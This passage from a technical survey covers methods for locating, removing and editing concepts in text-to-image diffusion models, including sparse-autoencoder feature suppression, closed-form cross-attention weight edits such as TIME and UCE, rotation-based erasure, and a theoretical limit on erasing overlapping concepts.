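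One method reduces the difference between each module's input and output activations to one number per step. This gives a curve over the whole generation process, averaged over 60 random starting points. The method then uses a rank correlation to compare the curve for a prompt such as "parachute" with the curve for an empty prompt. If the two curves aren't significantly correlated, the module counts as responsive to the concept. This selected six modules for parachutes and six for churches.

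They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is IoU applied to lists of modules. Some pairs of concepts from different categories reached 0.71. For example, two lists of six modules that share five contain seven different modules in total, so they score 5/7, or 0.71.

Part of this overlap may come from comparing each concept with an empty prompt, because a module that reacts to any text could then appear on every concept's list. Comparing "parachute" with "church" would better identify modules specific to parachutes. The rank correlation can also miss relevant modules. If a prompt doubles a module's activity at every step, the order of the values stays the same, so the correlation is perfect and the module isn't selected.

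The lists also vary somewhat with the choice of starting points. For parachutes, lists based on 50 of the 60 starting points had an average Jaccard index of 0.83 with the full list, and the lowest was 0.67. Lists for two different concepts can therefore overlap about as much as two lists for the same concept, and the method can hardly distinguish such pairs.

Li and colleagues also tried switching the selected modules off. The table gives averages over their six concepts:

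| Change to the selected modules | Concept not detected | CLIP score on other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2% | 25.75 |
| Weights set to zero | 87.5% | 21.47 |
| Outputs replaced with those from an empty prompt | 83.3% | 17.45 |

Zeroing removed the concepts from most pictures but made other pictures match their prompts less closely. A detector may also fail to find a church because the whole picture is unrecognisable, so the 87.5% figure probably overstates how selective the removal was.

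Replacing the outputs did more damage than zeroing them, even though the replacements came from the model itself. The combination may be unusual, as with swaps between two GAN pictures, because the rest of the network is still processing a prompt. Li and colleagues conclude that retraining the selected modules is better than zeroing them, so their final method edits weights.

### Re-expressing activations as sparse features

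If one channel or weight contributes to several concepts, a different description of the same activations may separate them better. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Bohacek and colleagues used to list visual concepts, can learn such a description. It turns an activation vector x into a longer list of features z and then tries to reconstruct x:

$$z=\operatorname{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

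TopK keeps the largest k entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the two matrices and the offset b to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the activations, so several features can involve the same units.

Suppose two units represent three concepts, with dogs along (1, 0), Van Gogh's style along (0, 1) and horses along (0.6, 0.8). A horse produces the activations (3, 4). Switching off the first unit to remove dogs would turn these into (0, 4), which lies along the direction for Van Gogh's style instead of the one for horses. A sparse autoencoder with one active feature would describe (3, 4) as 5 times the horse direction, with the dog feature at zero, so removing the dog feature would not change the horse's activations.

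The watermark edit in StyleGAN2 also worked better along a mixture of units than along single units, but it needed marked examples of the watermark. A sparse autoencoder finds its directions without labels, but a person or program then has to match the features to concepts.

### SAeUron

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on two cross-attention blocks in the second half of a U-Net, one for objects and one for styles. The model was a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 objects and 50 styles. Each block produces a vector of 1,280 numbers at each location of a 16×16 grid. The training data included these vectors from all 50 denoising steps, but not their locations.

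To match features with a concept, they generated pictures with and without it and computed a score for each feature i at each step:

$$\text{score}_i=\frac{\mu_i^{\text{with}}}{\sum_j\mu_j^{\text{with}}}-\frac{\mu_i^{\text{without}}}{\sum_j\mu_j^{\text{without}}}$$

Here μ is the feature's average activation. A feature that accounts for 4% of all feature activation in dog pictures and 0.5% in others scores 0.035. A feature that accounts for 5% in both cases scores zero. Unlike IoU, this score doesn't take into account where in the image the feature is active, though heatmaps showed that the chosen features were active on the object. Only about two features per object scored high enough to use.

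During generation, the method finds places where a chosen feature is above its average and multiplies it there by a negative number. This goes further than ablation because it reverses the feature instead of setting it to zero. If the concept then disappears, the feature must influence it, but ablation might not have been enough to remove it.

The benchmark's classifiers measured how often the target disappeared and how often other content remained recognisable. The table compares SAeUron with SalUn, which retrains selected weights:

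| Removed concept | Method | Target gone | Others of its kind kept | Other kind kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | SAeUron | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| Style | SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% |
| Object | SAeUron | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |
| Object | SalUn | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |

SAeUron had the best average for styles among the ten methods tested. For objects it came second to SalUn, and its main weakness was that after it removed an object, the classifier recognised the picture's style only 76.8% of the time. The benchmark is also a favourable setting, because the autoencoders trained on the same objects and styles they later had to remove. Cywiński and Deja report lower accuracy on concepts missing from that training.

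Other groups have measured very different side effects from SAeUron. When Mansi and colleagues used it to remove nudity, the CLIP score for ordinary prompts fell only from 31.3 to 30.9. In Li and colleagues' test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the score fell from 25.75 to 14.45 for nudity and to similar values for the other concepts. After they removed Van Gogh's style, none of five unrelated objects was detectable in any picture. Failure this uniform suggests that the method was breaking generation altogether. A mismatch between the autoencoder and the model is a plausible cause, but the published numbers aren't enough to confirm it.

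### One set of features for several blocks

SAeUron edits one block at a time, although a concept may be represented in several. *SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) trains a single autoencoder on four attention blocks and all 50 steps of SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model. The autoencoder has 10,240 features, 20 of which can be active at a location. Its input is the change a block makes to its activations, and small adapters compensate for differences between blocks. The features explain about 60% of the variation in these changes.

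To remove a concept, the method selects ten features in each block and subtracts their directions from the block's output at every step. The main setting multiplies the subtraction by 10, gives lower-ranked features smaller weights, and caps the total change. Without the cap, this would roughly cancel the tenth feature and strongly reverse the first, so this method also pushes features well past zero.

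On 142 prompts chosen to test for nudity, the number of pictures flagged by a nudity detector fell from 59 to 1. The best earlier method in the comparison left 16. The paper also reports a drop from 139 to 1, but those 139 pictures were chosen because the detector had flagged them. In both tests, the one remaining detection was a bare foot.

Styles were harder to remove. Lei and Yao tried to remove five, including Van Gogh's and cyberpunk. Using 50 features per block instead of 10 weakened the styles further but didn't remove them completely. The styles mostly disappeared on the prompts used to choose the features, so those features probably didn't generalise well to other prompts.

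This reverses SAeUron's pattern of doing better on styles than on objects, perhaps because the training pictures differed. SAeUron's autoencoders were trained on pictures combining 50 named styles with every object, while SharedSAE was trained on pictures generated from 10,000 ordinary photo captions, which probably mention few artistic styles. The concepts a sparse autoencoder can remove seem to depend heavily on its training pictures.

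Different kinds of object can also share a sparse feature. Feature 6223 is among the top ten in the bottleneck block for cats, dogs and horses, and follows the animal's body in all three, so suppressing it to remove horses could also affect cats and dogs. Removing an object can also leave some of its attributes behind. For example, removing a green truck left green in the background where the truck had been.

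Removing a horse or motorcycle sometimes produced a person with a similar outline. Lei and Yao think this happens because the early steps fix the layout and later steps fill it with something related. GANs also replaced some removed objects, such as a window with a painting, but removing trees from church images left walls in their place, not another tree-shaped object.

The relevant features also change during generation. In one early block, Lei and Yao compared each concept's five most active features at the first step with those at later steps. The average overlap fell from 0.746 to 0.485. The early block's share of the concept's activation generally decreased, while the shares of the bottleneck and a later block increased. A list of important features in a diffusion model may therefore need updating as the picture develops, whereas a GAN unit needs only one label.

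Even at fixed steps, the list depends on the random starting noise. Lists of the top ten features from different noise samples had an average Jaccard index of only 0.525, so Lei and Yao average over several noise samples. For object removal, they present example pictures of 16 concepts, and the edit worked on most of them.

### Transformers

Newer diffusion models often replace the U-Net with a transformer, which has no coarse bottleneck. Li and colleagues adapted *ConceptPrune* to one of these models, Stable Diffusion 3. The target concept was undetectable in 97.8% of pictures, but the CLIP score on other prompts fell from 25.37 to 15.16, so the pictures no longer matched their prompts. The same method had hardly changed that score on the older U-Net. The adaptation may have caused this drop, but the result shows that pruning can't simply be carried over with its old settings.

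Finding relevant modules carried over better to transformers. Li and colleagues used their selection method on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, both transformers, then retrained the chosen modules, after which concepts were undetectable in 96.8% and 93.2% of pictures respectively. These figures include the retraining, so they don't measure the effect of switching the modules off. Lei and Yao's TIDE (2026) is a sparse autoencoder for transformers that adjusts its input for the current step because activations change so much during generation.

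### Adding a feature

There is less evidence on insertion. In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) strengthened feature 4998 in SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL that needs only one to four steps, and the pictures took on a cartoon style. Suppressing feature 4913 removed nudity, but suppressing any one of the five most active church features did not remove churches. Churches therefore seem to depend on several features, much as sofas depend on dozens of GAN units.

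Xiahou and colleagues also found that stronger suppression removed more of the concept but could distort the picture or damage other content. They use the suppressed features to retrain one block, which avoids running an autoencoder during generation. They measured a 73% slowdown with SAeUron on SDXL-Turbo, whereas Cywiński and Deja reported a slowdown of about 10% on their own model.

A cartoon style affects the whole picture, so adding it is closer to changing a style channel than to putting a door in a wall. The removal methods can't test inserting an object at one place either. SAeUron multiplies a feature's activation, so an activation of zero stays zero. SharedSAE's subtraction also depends on the feature already being active. To repeat the door experiment, a researcher would have to set a door feature to a fixed positive value at one location, then compare the results on walls, trees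 and sky, as Bau and colleagues did with the church generator.

The grid would be fine enough, since one location in SAeUron's blocks covers 32×32 pixels of a 512×512 picture, the same patch size as layer4 of the church generator. The timing would be harder to get right. In the first few steps there is no sky yet, so a door feature might lead the model to draw a wall around the door. If the insertion starts too late, the layout may already be fixed, and the door may fail to appear for that reason alone. The experiment would therefore need to vary both the location and the step at which insertion begins, while keeping the prompt and starting noise the same.

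## Rewriting the weights of diffusion models

Editing a diffusion model's weights doesn't require choosing a step, because the network uses the same weights at every step. Santurkar and colleagues named two difficulties in applying the 2020 GAN edit to a real network: its layers aren't linear, and the edit can damage other concepts. In text-to-image models, the matrices that bring the prompt into cross-attention are linear, but editing them can still damage other concepts.

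### Two meanings of "key" and "value"

Each cross-attention layer multiplies a word's embedding c by two matrices, W_K and W_V, to get the word's attention key and attention value. In the GAN sense of these terms, the embedding is the key and both results are values. From here on, "input" and "output" replace "key" and "value" in the GAN sense.

The output of either matrix is Wc, so a formula can give the new weights directly, without the gradient descent that Bau and colleagues needed for a GAN layer. Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, also chose these matrices because their input does not depend on the noisy picture. Their method, TIME, edits all 32 of these matrices in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Together, the matrices hold 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters.

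The formula finds the best matrix for a given set of outputs, but the rest of the network is still nonlinear, so those outputs may not produce the picture the user wanted.

### Solving for the new matrix

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, give the more general version, known as UCE. Bau is one of the paper's authors. The user supplies a list E of embeddings to edit, each with a desired output v*, and a list P of embeddings to protect. With W₀ as the old matrix, the new one is

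$$W=\arg\min_W\sum_{i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W_0c_j\rVert^2$$

The first sum penalises edited words that miss their new outputs, and the second penalises protected words whose outputs change. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W(C_E+C_P)=\sum_{i\in E}v_i^*c_i^{\top}+W_0C_P,\qquad C_E=\sum_{i\in E}c_ic_i^{\top},\quad C_P=\sum_{j\in P}c_jc_j^{\top}$$

Subtracting W₀(C_E + C_P) from both sides and inverting leaves the change in the weights:

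$$W-W_0=\Big(\sum_{i\in E}(v_i^*-W_0c_i)\,c_i^{\top}\Big)(C_E+C_P)^{-1}$$

The inverse exists only if the embeddings on the two lists cover every direction. Gandikota and colleagues guarantee this by adding each coordinate direction to P. If P contains only these directions, scaled so that C_P = λI, the result is TIME, which penalizes changes in every direction equally. As *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) points out, UCE doesn't need to generate pictures or compute gradients through the model.

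### Comparison with the GAN edit

When E contains a single embedding c, the edit has rank one and almost the same form as in a GAN:

$$W=W_0+\frac{v^*-W_0c}{1+d^{\top}c}\,d^{\top},\qquad d=C_P^{-1}c$$

The GAN formula has dᵀk* in the denominator, without the 1, so the edited input gets exactly its new output. With the 1 in UCE's denominator, the output moves only a fraction q/(1 + q) of the way, where q = dᵀc. *SPEED* (2025) writes UCE with a weight α on the edit and β on the protection, which changes the fraction to αq/(β + αq). As β approaches zero, this fraction approaches 1 and the formula approaches the GAN one.

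| | GAN edit (2020) | TIME and UCE (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Image features at one location | Embedding of one word |
| Desired output | Features copied from another picture | The old matrix's output for another prompt |
| Meeting the target | Exact, in the linear formula | Traded off against a penalty |
| Protection | Average over locations in generated pictures | All directions equally (TIME), plus a chosen list (UCE) |

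The protection term matters most when two words have similar embeddings. Suppose "roses" is (1, 0), "poppies" is (0.6, 0.8) and λ is 0.1. TIME moves the output for "roses" 91% of the way to its target, but it also adds 55% of the full change to the output for "poppies". With "poppies" on the protected list, "roses" moves 87% of the way and "poppies" receives only 7% of the change.

### From roses to blue roses

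To make roses blue, a user gives TIME two prompts, "a pack of roses" and "a pack of blue roses". TIME pairs each word in the first with the same word in the second and ignores "blue". The two embeddings of "roses" still differ, because the text encoder computes each word's embedding from that word and the ones before it. TIME runs the second embedding through the old matrices and uses the results as the desired outputs for the first. The words before "blue" have identical embeddings in both prompts, so they act as protected entries.

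The edit takes about 0.4 seconds. Afterwards, "a vase of roses" produced blue roses, while the flowers in "a poppy field" stayed red.

Orgad and colleagues tested TIME on a set of such edits. Each came with five related prompts that should change and five neighbouring ones that shouldn't. After an edit from "a dog" to "a green dog", for example, "a puppy" should give a green puppy, but "a cat" shouldn't give a green cat. They left out 43 of the 147 edits because the unedited model couldn't reliably draw the result even from a full description. For the other 104, CLIP decided whether each picture was closer to the old description or the new one:

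| Pictures with the right description | Unedited model | TIME | Unedited model, full description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | 10.5% | 88.1% | 98.1% |
| Related prompts | 12.3% | 69.0% | 94.7% |
| Neighbouring prompts | 90.1% | 68.3% | 90.1% |

The edits usually worked, but they also raised the share of neighbouring pictures that matched the wrong description from about 10% to 32%. FID on ordinary captions did not reflect this damage and improved slightly, from 12.67 to 12.10.

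Increasing λ reduces the side effects but weakens the edit. On eight validation edits, raising λ from 0.1 to 100,000 increased the neighbouring score from 65% to 75% and cut the related score from 68% to 33%. Applying 82 edits at once with λ = 1,000 left the neighbouring score at only 47%.

CLIP can also count an edit as successful when the subject is missing, for example when a picture meant to show a green dog is very green but contains no dog. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Weight-Space Programming Add to Diffusion Editing?*, retested 24 of the edits with a vision-language model, which checked that the subject was present and that the picture matched the new description. On newly written scenes, TIME succeeded in 28.0% of pictures and UCE in 21.5%. TIME's success rate on the same prompts was 55.1% when measured with CLIP. The new scenes were hard, though, since the unedited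 model succeeded in only 40.4% of pictures when given the full description.

Gao and colleagues also asked language models to write a separate editing program for each case. Programs by GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 37.7% of pictures, compared with 27.7% for a handwritten extension of TIME that used the same fitting procedure. All 24 programs protected a chosen set of text embeddings exactly, by removing from the edit every direction in the span of those embeddings. This reverses the GAN formula, which makes the target exact and the protection approximate. The comparison was exploratory, and the pipeline that Gao and colleagues had named in advance as their main test showed no advantage over the handwritten method.

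### Erasing and balancing concepts

UCE can also erase a concept by mapping its name to the output for a more general concept. For example, it can map an artist's name to the output for "art". This changes what the name produces but leaves in place the layers that can draw the style. Erased concepts can sometimes be recovered.

Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion, one at a time. On average, a classifier's accuracy on the erased object fell from 78.2% to 2.6%, while its accuracy on the other nine rose from 78.2% to 79.8%. They didn't use a list of concepts to protect, so explicit protection can't explain why accuracy on the other nine held up. But the ten classes, which include churches, golf balls and French horns, have little in common, so this is an easy test of side effects.

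The list helps more with close neighbours. In Gao and colleagues' retest, adding protected prompts to UCE raised the CLIP score on neighbouring prompts from 73.0% to 86.8% and lowered success on the new scenes by less than a point.

Erasing many concepts at once eventually damages the whole model. Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some and protected the rest. FID on ordinary captions was 15.1 with 100 artists erased, close to the original 14.5, but 72.4 with 500 erased. They suggest that the model needs a critical mass of artists. But every artist they added to the erased list also came off the protected list, so the damage could partly reflect weaker protection. Erasing 500 artists while protecting a fixed set of others would separate the two effects.

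Another use is to balance the genders a model draws for a profession. The desired output is the profession's output plus adjustable amounts of the outputs for "male" and "female". No formula gives the right amounts, so the program generates test pictures, measures the balance and edits again. Once a profession is balanced, the program adds it to the protected list. On a scale where 0 is an even split and 1 is a single gender, the average over 35 professions fell from 0.67 to 0.22. TIME lowered it to 0.44, or to 0.31 with a protected list.

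### Where the knowledge sits

Orgad and colleagues chose cross-attention because text and image meet there, not because a test had located the knowledge. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, ran such a test on Stable Diffusion:

1. Generate a picture from a caption and store every layer's activations.
2. Add random noise to the embedding of the important word, such as "Van Gogh", so that the picture no longer matches the caption.
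3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one layer's stored activations at every step.
4. Use CLIP to check whether the picture matches the caption again. If it does, that layer carries the missing information.

In the U-Net, information about visual attributes was spread over many of the 70 layers, and different layers mattered for different attributes. The first self-attention layer mattered for style but not for objects, colour or action. Cross-attention layers mostly didn't matter, except for one in the middle block that affected actions.

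The success of TIME and UCE does not necessarily contradict this result, because the two kinds of experiment change different amounts of the network. Restoring one cross-attention layer leaves the noisy word in the other 15, while TIME edits all 16. Text reaches this U-Net only through cross-attention, so restoring all 16 layers together would necessarily bring back the original picture. Restoring one layer at a time can therefore miss information that several layers carry at once.

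The result for the text encoder was much simpler. For all four attributes, only the first self-attention layer mattered, at the last token of the subject's name. Basu and colleagues used this to build DiffQuickFix, which edits that layer with a formula in under a second. They report results comparable to fine-tuning at about 1,000 times the speed. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) lists other formula-based methods from the same period, including ReFACT, which also edits the text encoder, and EMCID, which can make more than 1,000 changes at once.

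### Edits that preserve angles

TIME and UCE edit each matrix by adding to it, which can change both the lengths of its columns and the angles between them. In *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) call these columns neurons and argue that edits should preserve the angles. They changed Stable Diffusion's cross-attention matrices in three ways and prompted it for a cat. Halving every weight had almost no effect. Rotating all the columns together changed what the model drew, and rotating each column separately ruined the picture. They conclude, mainly from a few pictures of this one concept, that a concept depends on the columns' directions and overall quality depends on the angles between them.

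Their edit multiplies the old matrix by a rotation P instead of adding to it (strictly, P can also include a reflection):

$$\min_{P^{\top}P=I}\lVert PWC_1-WC_*\rVert^2+\lVert PWC_0-WC_0\rVert^2$$

The columns of C₁ are the embeddings to erase, those of C_* are their replacements, and those of C₀ are the embeddings to protect. P can also be computed directly. It equals UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of M = W(C_*C₁ᵀ + C₀C₀ᵀ)Wᵀ.

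A rotation also preserves the angle between the outputs for any two words, so, unlike a rank-one edit, it can't give "cat" the output for "animal" while leaving the output for "animal" unchanged. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their results may fall between the old concept and its replacement. This matters little for erasure, which only requires that the cat not appear, but it makes the method less suitable for edits that need a specific result, such as turning roses blue.

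For many concepts at once, the full method stops matching names one by one. It treats the outputs for all the erased names as one space and steers it towards the space of their replacements. Sun and colleagues tested this by erasing 100 celebrities and running a face recogniser on the pictures:

| Method | Erased people recognised | Other people recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 99.2% | 97.5% |
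| UCE | 58.7% | 76.8% |
| *SPEED* | 5.2% | 92.7% |
| Rotation, matching names one by one | 7.6% | 91.4% |
| Rotation, full method | 3.4% | 94.4% |

The full method did best, but the table doesn't support the claim that adding to the weights is the core problem, because *SPEED* also adds to the weights and did slightly better than the rotation that matches names one by one. Much of the improvement at this scale seems to come from treating the names as a group. The case for rotation is stronger for single objects. Across five classes, CLIP still recognised the erased object in 4.6% of pictures after the rotation, 14.0% after UCE and 21.8% after *SPEED*.

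### When concepts overlap

A better formula may not be enough if the model represents two concepts in nearly the same way. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that this overlap limits every erasure method. They record the activations of one cross-attention layer for many prompts and treat each concept as a region of activation space. The entanglement coefficient κ is the share of the target concept's region that other concepts also occupy. They estimate κ in Stable Diffusion 1.4 at 0.89 for dogs, 0.81 for horses and 0.27 for castles.

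Their theorem rests on two main assumptions:

- The probability that a concept appears in the picture can change by at most L times the distance the activations move.
- Successful erasure moves every activation in the target's region by at least some minimum distance.

Suppose a prompt always produced a horse, and after the edit it does so with a probability of at most ε. The probability has dropped by at least 1 − ε, so the activations must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L. If other concepts share part of the horse region, their activations move too. The average movement γ for other concepts then satisfies

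$$\gamma\ge\frac{\kappa(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

The more a concept overlaps with others, and the more completely an edit removes it, the more the edit must disturb the others. If there is any overlap, no edit can completely erase the concept and leave the others unchanged.

The proof also needs a seemingly demanding regularity condition to get from overlapping regions to affected prompts. Horse prompts could share most of their region with donkey prompts, but if donkeys account for only 1% of the other prompts, the average disturbance could be small. The theorem also concerns activations rather than pictures. The smoothness assumption limits how much harm a given movement in the activations can do, but it doesn't guarantee any harm, so the activations for a donkey prompt could move and the model could still draw a donkey.

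Whether neighbours really suffer is therefore a question for the experiments. Wang and colleagues tested 13 methods on dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles. The table shows five of them, with preservation relative to the unedited model:

| Method | Target absent when named | Related concepts preserved | Unrelated concepts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6% | 88.6% | 99.3% |
| TRUST (the selective fine-tuning of Mansi and colleagues) | 94.2% | 76.4% | 98.0% |
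| CPE | 99.6% | 71.9% | 99.6% |
| RECE | 99.4% | 56.1% | 93.5% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 18.0% | 70.8% |

None of the 13 methods removed the target from more than 90% of pictures while preserving more than 80% of related ones. Even CPE, which left unrelated concepts almost untouched, lost more than a quarter of the related ones.

The link with κ itself is less certain. STEREO preserved 32% of related pictures for castles and only 2% for dogs, with the other three animals in the order that κ predicts. But four of the five targets are animals. When Wang and colleagues added snakes, fish, trees, butterflies and cars and averaged over four methods, preservation fell only from 65.0% to 58.8% as κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83. Their estimate for castles rose from 0.27 to 0.77 when measured at an earlier denoising step, and to 0.72 in SDXL. They rely on the ranking of concepts, which was more stable. In FLUX,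 erasure also harmed related concepts more than unrelated ones, but their estimate of κ didn't work there.

### What a word calls up

Edits to cross-attention change what the model draws for a word, whereas GAN rewriting changed what the generator draws in a visual context. The GAN edit that put hats on horses responded to the features of a horse's head. TIME could link "a horse" to "a horse wearing a hat", but that edit would respond to the word. If the prompt mentions only a farmyard and the model adds a horse, that horse could easily have no hat.

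Text embeddings also don't specify a location in the picture. The reversed rule about light in kitchens depended on features at the table that reflected a distant window. A prompt can describe a scene with a window and a dim table, but it doesn't change how the two are related. TIME needs only two prompts, though, and no example pictures or marked regions. Like GAN rewriting, it can't teach the model to draw anything new.

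No published study seems to have rewritten a visual rule of this kind inside a diffusion model. Sun and colleagues list relations between objects among the things erasure methods have yet to handle. The nearest equivalent of the GAN edit would change a layer that processes image features, using the features at horses' heads as inputs. Those features change as the noise disappears, so a direction that matches a horse's head at step 40 might match nothing at step 5. An experimenter would have to find a direction that works across many steps or use a different edit for each stage of denoising.
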